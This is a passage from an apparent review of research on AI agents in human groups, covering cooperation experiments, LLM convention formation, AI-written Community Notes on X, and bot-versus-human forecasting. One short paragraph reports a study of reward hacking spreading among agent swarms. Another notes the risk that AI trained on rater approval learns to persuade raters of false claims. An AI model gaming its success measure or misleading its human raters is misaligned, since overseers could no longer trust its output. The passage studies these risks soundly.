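Bots can have even more effect when they control who interacts with whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had 1,024 people in 64 networks play a game in which players could pay to benefit others. When bots intervened in people's choice of partners, the cooperation rate rose from 60.4% to 79.4% over the game. This worked better than the other uses of bots they tried. Hemmatian and colleagues expect an AI that controls a group's links to change the group's behaviour more than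 any single member could. Such an AI would harm the whole group if its goal were badly chosen.

Helpful AI members can also give people a reason to do less. *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) simulates groups of six that face a shared danger. Suppose each member starts with 100 points and can contribute 10. If at least three members contribute, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything. If three of the six are AI agents that always contribute, the group is already safe, and a person who contributes ends with 90 points instead of 100. If the AI agents never contribute, all three people must contribute to protect the group, and one who doesn't can expect 10 points on average instead of 90.

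The simulated people copied whichever strategy paid better, so they contributed less when the AI agents contributed more. When the group needed five contributors, however, reliable AI agents made people more likely to contribute, because the difficult target became achievable. Terrucha and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with real participants. Groups of six AI agents succeeded more often than groups of six people, but groups of three people and three AI agents did no better than the all-human groups. People in the mixed groups earned more on average, perhaps because they left some of the effort to the AI.

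### Stories and opinions in mixed networks

Language models let researchers run experiments on tasks with no single right answer. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) had participants pass short stories around a five-by-five grid for 25 rounds. In each round, the participant at each position chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. Every network started from the same story. One network consisted of people and another of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The third was supposed to be half people and half AI, but the totals imply 254 people and 371 AI turns, or about 41% people.

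Separate raters, who did not know who had written each story, gave the AI-only stories an average of 3.57 out of 5 for creativity. The human-only stories averaged 2.48 and the mixed ones 2.33, so adding AI members did not raise creativity ratings above those of the human-only stories.

The results were more favourable to mixing people and AI on diversity, which Shiiku and colleagues measured by how little the stories' wording overlapped. The AI-only stories were the most varied at first but became more alike as the agents converged on cosmic themes and words such as "celestial". People tended to keep John, the cat and the keys. The mixed network began about as varied as the human one, became steadily more varied and led in the final rounds, but the AI-only network had the highest average over the whole experiment.

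The AI-only network's decline is an example of homogenisation, and the mixed network's rise suggests that people can counteract it. Hemmatian and colleagues attribute the mixed network's success to people adding novelty while AI preserves continuity, but Shiiku and colleagues found that people preserved the original story while AI discarded it. The evidence for either explanation is weak. There seems to have been only one network of each kind, judging by the participant numbers, so a second run might have ranked them differently. Stories can also differ in wording but tell much the same tale.

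In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) used a similar grid to study opinions on whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. One network was made up of people, another of xAI's model Grok, and the third was half and half. Each began with a slight majority of statements on one side, such as 14 against 11. For eight rounds, participants picked the neighbouring statement they thought the group would most likely agree with, then reworded it to fit the group's likely view. The people did not know which statements came from AI.

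Gaubert and colleagues measured polarisation as the variance of the statements, scoring yes as 1, no as −1 and neutral as 0. A 14–11 split between yes and no gives 0.99. After eight rounds, polarisation was 0.45 in the human network, 0.36 on average in the Grok networks and 0.20 in the mixed network. Neighbours also agreed most in the mixed network.

This might mean the AI members helped people find common ground, but Gaubert and colleagues ran the human and mixed networks only once each and call their results preliminary. They ran the Grok network 21 times, and its final scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3. If human networks vary as much, the gap of 0.25 between the human and mixed networks could easily be due to chance.

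Polarisation could also fall without people gaining influence. In the mixed network, the "no" side disappeared. When Gaubert and colleagues told Grok to give its own opinion rather than the group's likely view, final polarisation in the AI-only networks averaged 0.57 instead of 0.36. Whoever writes the AI members' instructions may therefore affect how much disagreement remains.

### The proposed inverted U

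Hemmatian and colleagues propose that a few well-placed AI members improve a group's coordination and search, but that once people are in the minority, trust and shared understanding erode and performance falls. Plotted against the share of AI members, performance would then form an upside-down U.

The rising half of the curve has experimental support, including the colouring game with three bots. For the falling half, Hemmatian and colleagues rely on a 2026 paper by Gonzalez and others that sets out a framework for human-AI teams. Hemmatian and colleagues label several of their other predictions as conjectures but not this one, though they later list it among those that still need testing. A proper test would keep the task the same and raise the share of AI members in small steps, but the experiments described so far compare at most three mixes.

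| Experiment | Measure | People only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirado and Christakis, colouring game | Median time to solve | Baseline | Up to 55.6% faster with 15% bots | Not compared |
| Earlier experiment described by Terrucha and colleagues | Groups that avoid the danger | Baseline | No better | Better |
| Shiiku and colleagues, stories | Creativity, out of 5 | 2.48 | 2.33 | 3.57 |
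| Shiiku and colleagues, stories | Diversity, average over all rounds | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gaubert and colleagues, opinions | Final polarisation | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Only polarisation is best in the middle, and only if less disagreement counts as better. In the final rounds of the story experiment, diversity also peaked in the middle, but creativity was lowest there. How results change with the mix of people and AI seems to depend on the task and on what researchers measure. If AI is much better than people at a task, a group's results may keep improving as people become the minority, even if those people trust the group less. When people and AI make different mistakes, as in some diagnostic groups, a mixed group can do better than either alone.

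The effect of AI members also depends on more than their share of the group. In the colouring game, the share of bots stayed at 15%, but their effect varied with their position and randomness. The inverted U is a reasonable hypothesis for work that depends on mutual understanding, but the evidence does not support it as a general rule.

### Conventions and tipping points

When most members of a group are AI agents, the agents may develop shared habits that nobody chose. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied populations of 24 agents that all ran on the same language model. Two agents at a time picked letters from a list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. The agents remembered only their last five interactions and were not told that they belonged to a larger population. Still,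 every population settled on a single letter. With three of the four models tested, this took no more than about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

The populations favoured some letters even when individual agents did not. Agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1, choosing between Q and M, picked M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third interaction, they picked it 56.3% of the time. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Each extra choice of M also made M more likely to succeed with the next partner, so the preference grew. Testing the agents one at a time, before they had any history, would have shown no bias.

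Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions by adding committed agents that always used the other letter. Earlier experiments with people had put the tipping point at about 25% of the group. In the AI populations, it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population already used, so Hemmatian and colleagues overstate the match when they write that AI populations reproduce this effect "almost exactly". The 2% came from a population of 48, where a single agent was enough. In a population of 24, 67% means 16 agents, which is a majority. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker convention without any committed agents.

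A minority of people could probably change such a population's convention too, at least in this game. The committed agents only repeated a letter, and the others did not know who their partners were, so six people doing the same should have the same effect. Outside the game, agents might know which members were human and give their choices more or less weight. Operators can also cheaply add AI agents, which reduces the human share of the population. Six people are a quarter of a population of 24 but only 0.25% of one of 2,400. Even a quarter might be far too few if people wanted to replace a strong convention with a weak one.

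Ashery and colleagues left mixed populations of people and AI agents for future work. In October 2026, Yasseri and colleagues still wrote that convention formation and minority influence in such groups needed direct investigation. A human minority's influence may depend more on its control over the agents' instructions than on its size, because people who can rewrite those instructions would not need to change the agents' behavior by example.

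Speed could further weaken a human minority. Hemmatian and colleagues conjecture that mixed groups drift towards the AI members' pace unless someone imposes human-paced checkpoints. AI agents can copy themselves, reset and form new links much faster than people, so they may agree among themselves before the people have explored the alternatives.

A hypothetical version of the letter game illustrates how this might work. Suppose a population contains 18 AI agents, each of which remembers its last five interactions, and six committed people. If everyone plays equally often, there is about a 78% chance that an AI agent's memory includes at least one of the people. If the AI agents play ten rounds among themselves for every round with everyone, the chance falls to about 12%. The people would still make up a quarter of the population, but most AI agents would not remember interacting with any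 of them. The story and opinion experiments do not test the conjecture, because every position contributed once per round.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports that reward hacking can emerge in swarms of AI agents and spread from one agent to another. An agent is reward hacking when it games the measure of success instead of doing the task properly.

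### When people bring AI's influence with them

AI can also influence a group that has no AI members if people use it beforehand and then bring its words and judgments into the discussion. This influence involves no displacement, meaning the loss of a role to an AI system, because people keep every role in the group.

In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) asked 97 people to answer five customer complaints with ChatGPT's help. Hidden instructions made the chatbot either warm and empathetic or formal. Each participant then discussed the work face to face for about five minutes with an interviewer who did not know which version the participant had used. The interviewer asked, among other things, what approach a customer service team should agree on.

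Some overlap between the chatbot's words and the participant's was inevitable because both were discussing the same complaints, so Riedl and colleagues compared each participant's speech with the words of their own chatbot and with the chatbot words seen by someone in the other condition. On average, a spoken turn contained 3.00 words from the participant's own chatbot and 2.79 from the other. The difference is statistically significant but is only about one extra word every five turns. It shows that the chatbot's style carried over into conversation, but it is much weaker evidence that people's judgments changed.

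In their second experiment, 20 teams (69 people in all) spent 40 minutes on a puzzle while a voice assistant played recorded messages at fixed intervals. Teams talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned. They also became more likely to adopt its names for important objects, by 6 percentage points overall and by 15 when the assistant was helpful and sounded human. Teams with an unhelpful assistant resisted its names for important objects but adopted its names for minor ones. Most participants (77%) did not see the assistant as a team member, so an AI can direct people's attention even if they don't accept it as a colleague.

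The assistant's messages were recordings, and Riedl and colleagues concede that a printed instruction sheet would probably have similar effects. But an instruction sheet reaches one team and a manager can check it, whereas one AI model may answer millions of people and word each answer differently. If it nudges them all the same way, their errors become correlated. A panel whose members all consulted the same chatbot might therefore contain less independent judgment than its size suggests.

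### From the laboratory to everyday use

Participants in these experiments were mostly strangers who had little at stake and did not have to work together again. Real colleagues may learn over months when to ignore an AI member, or they may stop practising the skills they need to judge it. A short experiment cannot show which happens. The experiments also fixed the goal and the rules in advance, so participants could not choose them, and making those choices might be how people keep the most influence.

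The participants often didn't know which contributions came from AI, and knowing can change how they respond. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment in which bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate, but lost this advantage once participants learned they were dealing with bots. The language models in most of these studies are also much weaker than current ones. The mechanisms, such as a little randomness freeing a stuck group, are therefore more likely to apply to real groups than the exact percentages or thresholds.

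Some effects continue after the AI is removed. Yasseri and colleagues report an experiment in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to give way to each other. Steering assistance made them less likely to give way in return when their partner had done so, even after the researchers switched the assistance off.

Records of everyday AI use avoid some limits of laboratory experiments but provide little evidence about groups. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgments with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".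 More than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's.

Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds of severe potential were rarer. When they included moderate cases, the rate for any of the three was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. These figures measure the potential for harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief or acted on one appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Both rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to the chat to say so.

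In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average, so user satisfaction is a poor test of whether people keep their influence. Moderate and severe cases became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people who gave feedback may have changed.

Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who values a forest but is short of time and asks an AI to write a public comment to the council on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates the person's view, they have taken part in the decision without expressing what they want. The council would still count the comment as a human contribution.

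They also connect such cases to gradual disempowerment. People will probably compete with people who use AI before they compete with AI systems that work alone. If those users' output is faster or better, it could displace the work of people who don't use AI, even if it reflects the users' own values less faithfully. Important work could then gradually reflect less of what people want, even though people still formally do it.

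## AI writers and human raters on X's Community Notes

Community Notes is a fact-checking system on the social network X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears beneath a post for all readers only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes, but only people may rate them. Within nine months, AI was writing about half of the notes readers saw. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so outside researchers can study what happened to human writers and how much human raters still decide.

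### From request to display

Any user can request a note on a post. X also counts weaker signs of doubt, such as users asking its chatbot Grok whether a post is true. Human writers can propose a note on any post, but AI writers must choose from lists of posts that users have questioned. Raters then mark each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the system records as 1, 0.5 or 0. The rating form labels the notes that AI wrote.

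A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide what everyone sees. X instead uses a bridging algorithm, which looks for agreement between camps. As Li, De and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, its core model predicts the rating that rater u will give note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is compared with others. The factors f_u and f_n describe the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that a rater's factor is usually negative for people on the left and positive for people on the right. If a rater and a note lean the same way, the product of their factors is positive and accounts for some of the rater's approval. The approval that remains is i_n, the note's helpfulness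 score.

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that, to be displayed, a note currently needs a score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass further checks. Since November 2025, a second model has also been able to approve some notes with fewer ratings.

Suppose two notes each have 20 ratings, 18 of them "helpful". To keep the arithmetic simple, let μ + i_u be 0.3 for every rater and the viewpoint factor be −1 for everyone on the left and +1 for everyone on the right.

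| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the left | 9 of 10 | 18 of 18 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the right | 9 of 10 | 0 of 2 |
| Note's viewpoint factor | 0 | −0.51 |
| Note's helpfulness score | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Displayed? | Yes | No |

Note A's average rating is 0.9 on both sides, which is 0.6 above what these raters usually give. Note B has the same overall average, but only because 18 of its raters came from the left. Its average is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, and the midpoint of those is 0.5, just 0.2 above the usual rating.

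The final scores are lower than 0.6 and 0.2 because the algorithm penalises high scores. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty works like about nine extra ratings that show no approval. Note A's score is therefore 0.6 × 20 / (20 + 8.97), or 0.41. With the same average, it would need at least 18 ratings to reach the threshold, and with only ten it would score 0.32 and stay hidden.

*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025; since updated with data to June 2026) found that X displayed only 9.4% of notes written since the start of 2024. Another 87.1% were still marked "needs more ratings", and raters had rejected the rest.

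### How AI came to write half of the displayed notes

Li and colleagues, several of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed in 2025 that AI and people both write notes but only people rate them. They argued that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes rather than who drafts them. AI could respond faster and cover more posts, and it could learn from the ratings what people with different views find helpful. They also warned that AI might write persuasive but inaccurate notes, human writers might lose interest, notes might sound alike, and raters might not keep up.

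X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Later that month, Nathan Young announced in *World's First AI Community Note* (2025) that a team of outside developers had got an AI-written note displayed. In *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), Purnell counted 93 AI notes in September, or 0.2% of all notes written. By February 2026 there were 8,109, or 10.5%.

AI's share of displayed notes grew even faster. In November 2025, the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes that the public saw each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of them, according to Mantzarlis's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* (2026). The tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, which also counts notes that AI drafts and people help revise, shows a one-day peak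 of 58.8% on 5 May.

SpaceXAI, the company that runs Community Notes, has its own AI writer, the Community Writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter et al., 2026) reports that it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes in June 2026. Mantzarlis describes the people behind the AI accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, but the Community Writer uses several accounts, so some of the eight accounts may have belonged to the company.

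Human writing was also concentrated, though much less so. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that the most productive 7.5% of authors, several thousand people, wrote half of the displayed notes since 2024. When eight accounts write half the notes, their settings affect which topics and languages get notes. Keith Coleman, a vice-president at X, told Mantzarlis that the growing number of AI notes on display shows that people value them.

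### Inside the Community Writer

The Community Writer uses the same public interface and follows the same rules as outside AI writers. A new writer must pass automatic checks on 50 test notes. After that, its daily limit depends mainly on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes displayed minus the number rejected, divided by the number that count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and one of 20% allows 500. Human raters therefore control how many notes each AI writer can propose as well as which ones appear.

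Miller and colleagues describe how the system worked in June 2026. It first chose posts, using a model that estimated from each post's content, author and popularity whether a note on it would be displayed. The model had learned from earlier posts, including those on which only people had written notes. It tended to drop posts that few people saw, because a note usually needed at least ten ratings to be displayed.

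Two versions of Grok then research the remaining posts. One is a general model with detailed instructions. SpaceXAI trained the other on Community Notes data to write notes that people find helpful. Either can decline to write a note if the post does not need one or it cannot find good enough sources. Otherwise it writes up to three drafts, and another model picks the best.

Each chosen draft then faces three filters:

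- One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful.
- One looks for mistakes that the system has made before, by comparing the draft with its 100 latest displayed notes and 100 recent failures.
- One compares screenshots of the post and the cited sources. If a note says that a photograph is old, for example, the same photograph must appear in the older source.

After submitting a note, the system checks every minute how many people on the left, in the centre and on the right have rated it and how they rated it. It can delete a note after three ratings if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail, and it applies a less strict test from the fifth rating onwards. It may also propose a revised note one or three hours later.

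The largest list of candidate posts includes those with only a single indirect sign of doubt. Over four weeks in June, the system narrowed that list as follows:

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| On the list | 682,889 |
| Chosen by the selection model | 116,649 |
| Draft written | 76,787 |
| Note submitted to raters | 8,981 |
| Note displayed | 946 |

Human raters saw notes on fewer than one in eight of the posts for which the system had written a draft.

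This filtering saves raters a lot of time. The Community Writer's notes received 22% of all ratings but made up 52% of displayed notes. It therefore needed about a quarter as many ratings per displayed note as other writers did. Some of this saving comes from deleting weak notes before more people rate them, so the difference does not mean that the Community Writer's notes are four times as good.

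### Addition or displacement

Miller and colleagues argue that AI notes add to human ones. They found that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% between the four weeks to 1 September 2025 and the four weeks to 20 September 2026. Among posts with a displayed note in June 2026, 42% had no note proposed by a human and 30% had none proposed by an AI.

AI clearly added many notes, but the same figures suggest that it also replaced some human ones. For every 100 notes displayed daily before AI, 186 were displayed daily a year later. If the Community Writer still accounted for 52% of the total, as it did in June, everyone else accounted for 89 of those 186. Some of the 89 were by other AI writers, so the number of displayed notes by people would have fallen by at least 11%. This estimate is rough because it applies June's share to September's total.

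The 42% figure does not show how many posts would have had no note without AI writers. Miller and colleagues infer that human contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. In some of these cases, a person might have written a note if AI had not written one first. X could estimate how often by barring AI writers from a random sample of posts.

Purnell found no downward trend in the number of notes people proposed, which stayed between about 60,000 and 70,000 a month from September 2025 to February 2026. However, AI was still writing only about an eighth of all notes when Purnell's data ended in March, and its share of displayed notes passed half after that.

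Human participation had started to weaken before AI arrived. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 40% of people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023 were still writing a year later, compared with 34% of those who started in the first half of 2024. The share of notes shown publicly had also been falling since May 2024. In a 2025 article for the news site *Indicator*, Mantzarlis reported that the number of people writing notes each month had mostly declined that year too. AI may have made these trends worse.

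AI writers could drive human writers away by taking up raters' time. Fewer human notes would then be displayed, and people whose notes nobody sees might stop writing them. This would be a case of withdrawal, in which people leave because AI has made taking part less useful or rewarding. To test whether display keeps people writing, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared newcomers whose first notes scored just above 0.40, the score needed for display, with those whose notes scored just below. The two groups' notes should be about equally good, so any difference in how many people write again is probably due to display. Their first analysis found that display raised the chance of writing again by 5%, but their updated analysis found no clear effect. So there is little evidence so far that AI drives human writers away in this way.

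### Do AI notes succeed more often?

Studies disagree about whether X displays a larger share of AI notes than of human ones. Purnell found that it displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that raters had either approved or rejected, they approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) also found a higher display rate for AI notes, 14.1% against 9.0%. But when Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026, X displayed 13.1% of its notes and 18.0% of human notes on the same posts. CJR's early analysis found no obvious difference.

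The studies compared different sets of notes. Purnell's study and the one by De and colleagues both used notes from across the platform, where AI has several advantages. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about any post. X also limits the output of AI writers with poor records. About 18% of the human notes in Purnell's data argue that a post is not misleading, and X does not show such notes to ordinary readers. Excluding these notes would raise the human success rate to at most 10.8%, so they explain only a small part of the gap.

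Li and Bakker avoided these problems by comparing notes on the same posts, but their AI writer was at a different disadvantage because it had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes were written before the AI note appeared. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. If raters gave both notes an average of 0.5 above their usual rating, the note with 51 ratings would score 0.43 and X would display it, while the note with 22 would score 0.36 and stay hidden.

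To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18 for human notes. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them equal ratings 71% of the time, and preferred the AI note in 54% of the remaining cases. Raters on the left and in the centre rated AI notes about 0.1 higher than human notes on a 0-to-1 scale, but raters on the right rated them only about 0.01 higher. AI notes therefore had a modest advantage with raters, and choosing suitable posts probably accounts for much of the larger gap in Purnell's data.

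Raters often complained that AI notes were unnecessary. On posts with both AI and human notes, they made this complaint in 37% of the less favourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes. Li and Bakker's system sometimes fact-checked jokes as if they were serious claims.

None of these studies measured whether the notes were true. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about Covid-19 accurate, but that study appeared before X allowed AI writers.

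### What raters still control

| Role | Before September 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Volunteers | Volunteers and AI |
| Selecting what gets attention | Volunteers choose which posts to write about | Volunteers still can, but AI also chooses posts and discards most of its own drafts |
| Judging | Volunteer raters | Volunteer raters, though AI can delete its notes before they reach a verdict |
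| Carrying out | X's software | X's software |
| Setting goals and rules | The company | The company |

Raters have kept false AI notes off the site. CJR describes one that said Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, although he was serving his second term when the note was written. Another AI note wrongly claimed that a video of an October 2025 protest in Boston dated from 2017. X never displayed that note, but screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a now-deleted post. Raters' votes on whether to display a note cannot prevent this kind of harm, because raters have to see a draft before they can reject it.

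Disagreement between raters blocks far more AI notes than rejection does. In Purnell's data, raters rejected 2.3% of AI notes, while 71.5% had no verdict. About a third of those without a verdict had too few ratings. The algorithm blocked the rest because their early support came mostly from one political side. If raters' opinions changed, the outcome for many notes could therefore change too, which is evidence that raters have real influence as well as formal authority.

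Raters also influence future notes, because SpaceXAI trains its models on raters' past votes. If raters began to prefer shorter notes, for example, the models could learn to write them. But this influence depends on the models' predictions. If a filter wrongly predicts that raters would dislike a draft, nobody sees the draft, so nobody can correct the prediction.

Human writers partly check the AI's choice of posts, because they can write about posts it skipped and the selection model learns from the notes that succeed. This check would weaken if human writers left, even if the number of raters stayed the same.

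Learning from recent votes brings another risk. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, an AI that updates too quickly learns from beliefs it has just shaped. The filter that looks for past mistakes relies on the system's own latest notes, and at June's rate its 100 displayed examples covered about one day. If raters get used to a style of note, the filter might treat their habit as evidence that the style is good.

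AI that learns to win raters' approval may also learn to persuade them of false claims. Purnell assumes that raters spend 90 seconds on each rating, which may be too little time to notice that a well-sourced note has left out an important fact. Li and colleagues suggest having one AI attack a note and another defend it while a person decides. This could help raters find errors, but they would then rely on AI for some of the checking as well as the writing.

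The raters have no vote on the rules. SpaceXAI sets the score a note needs to be displayed, runs the largest AI writer and chooses how to train it. The data and scoring code are public, so outsiders can at least recalculate the scores and check whether the company's notes get special treatment.

### When people suggest changes and AI rewrites

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which let people influence the wording of AI-written notes. An experienced contributor flags a post, and Grok drafts a note. Other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, and the AI decides which suggestions to adopt.

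De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. Notes generally improved with revision, especially after suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim. But X displayed only 1.8% of them, mainly because they received few ratings. They had a median of five raters, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. Only 41% of people who rated the first version also rated the second, so each revision depended on largely new raters. The collaborative notes did extend coverage, since 76.5% of the posts had no other proposed note.

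The AI acted on 38% of contributors' criticisms of its sources and 31% of their suggestions about style or formatting, but only 4% of their objections to the use of AI and 1% of their value judgments. It also rarely acted on comments about whether the post needed a note. Contributors could correct details more easily than they could change the note's purpose, although they could still vote against displaying it.

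### Publishing by precedent

Professional fact-checkers who took part in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) saw promise in community fact-checking but criticised its slow publication and uneven quality. In November 2026, Laprevotte proposed a rule for displaying more notes sooner. It compares a new note's ratings with the ratings that earlier notes had when X approved them. The rule doesn't use the notes' text, so an old note about vaccines could serve as a precedent for a new one about an election.

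The rule uses four measures for each political side: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters and the number of raters with strong views. To qualify, a new note must do at least as well on all eight measures as five notes that X has already displayed. It also needs support worth about eight typical ratings, and it must still qualify after one more strongly negative rating. The rule blocks the note if any previously rejected note did at least as well on every measure.

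Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. X would have displayed 35,945 more notes, an increase of 39%, if it had used the rule alongside its existing system. To judge the quality of these additional notes, Laprevotte used ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. The ratings were favourable 85.8% of the time for the additional notes and 90.8% of the time for the notes X actually displayed.

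Under the proposal, human raters would still decide which notes are shown, because every note would need new ratings from people on both sides. The proposal would also follow their opinions more closely than the current system in one respect. Under the current system, if one more person rated Note A "somewhat helpful", its score would fall from 0.414 to 0.407, even though that rating is above the person's usual level of 0.3. Under Laprevotte's rule, a rating above a person's usual level can never count against a note.

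However, the rule would give early raters more influence and later ones less. X currently lets a note's status change for two weeks before locking it. Of the notes the new rule added before that point, 34.1% would no longer have qualified by the end, but they would stay on display unless X checked them again. In the test, ratings from people who joined after November 2025 did not count, because the rule had no estimate of their viewpoints. X would have to update those estimates regularly to avoid shutting out newcomers.

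Small groups would also find it harder to suppress notes and easier to promote them. In Laprevotte's simulations, one established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4% under the current system. But five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes displayed, up from 4.0%.

Two other ideas could give human raters less say over which notes are shown. Li and colleagues suggest reusing an approved note when the same claim appears in another post. Software would then decide whether the earlier verdict applied, though people might be able to vote against the match. Purnell's recommendations also cover AI note raters. If AI ratings helped determine which notes are shown, the rule that only people decide what readers see would no longer hold.

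## Forecasting tournaments after AI drew level with the best people

People still judge what AI writes on Community Notes, but in forecasting tournaments AI competes with them at making the judgments. Researchers can measure who judged better once the outcomes are known. During 2026, the best AI systems drew level with the best human forecasters. Human forecasts still improve some combined predictions, but how much they add depends heavily on the questions.

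### From many probabilities to one score

Metaculus, a forecasting platform founded in 2015, asks its users questions such as whether a company will file for a stock market listing by a certain date. Each user gives a probability and can change it as news arrives. The platform combines these probabilities into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. If five equally recent forecasts are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 90%, the community prediction is 30%.

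A prediction market combines opinions through trade. A contract might pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Traders who think the event is more likely than that buy contracts and push the price up, and the more money they risk, the further they move it.

A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time always scores 0.25. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so someone who believes the chance is 70% and says so has an expected score of 0.21. Claiming 90% instead would worsen it to 0.25. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

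Metaculus compares the bot team with the human team using the score 100 × ln(b / h), where b is the probability the bot team gave to what happened and h is the probability the human team gave it. If the bots gave an event a 60% chance, the people gave it 70%, and it happened, the bots score −15.4. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus picks its professional forecasters, or Pros, for their accuracy and clearly explained reasoning. In spring 2026, ten Pros answered 99 of the 297 scored questions in a tournament for bots. They had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

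Metaculus chose the ten bots for the team by their results on questions the Pros had not answered, so that no bot would be picked for lucky guesses on the questions both groups answered. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score in each comparison so far. The last column converts these scores into a typical probability.

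| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome if the Pros gave it 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The Pros' lead in summer 2026 was much too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), and so was the bots' improvement since spring. The bots' large improvement came between mid-2025 and early 2026. In spring 2026 the Pros still did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin.

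Individual Pros kept a clearer lead. Wilson reports that they took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. Pooling forecasts may help bots more than it helps people. The best single bot in spring scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Each Pro could learn from the other nine before answering, so an individual Pro's forecast probably already includes some of the benefit of teamwork.

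Adding more bots eventually made the bot team worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, slightly worse than the ten-bot team from the third quarter of 2024. The median of a team that large depends mostly on ordinary bots, and many of them run on the same few models, so their errors don't cancel. A platform that admitted every bot and weighted them equally could lose most of the benefit of the best ones.

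### The Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench

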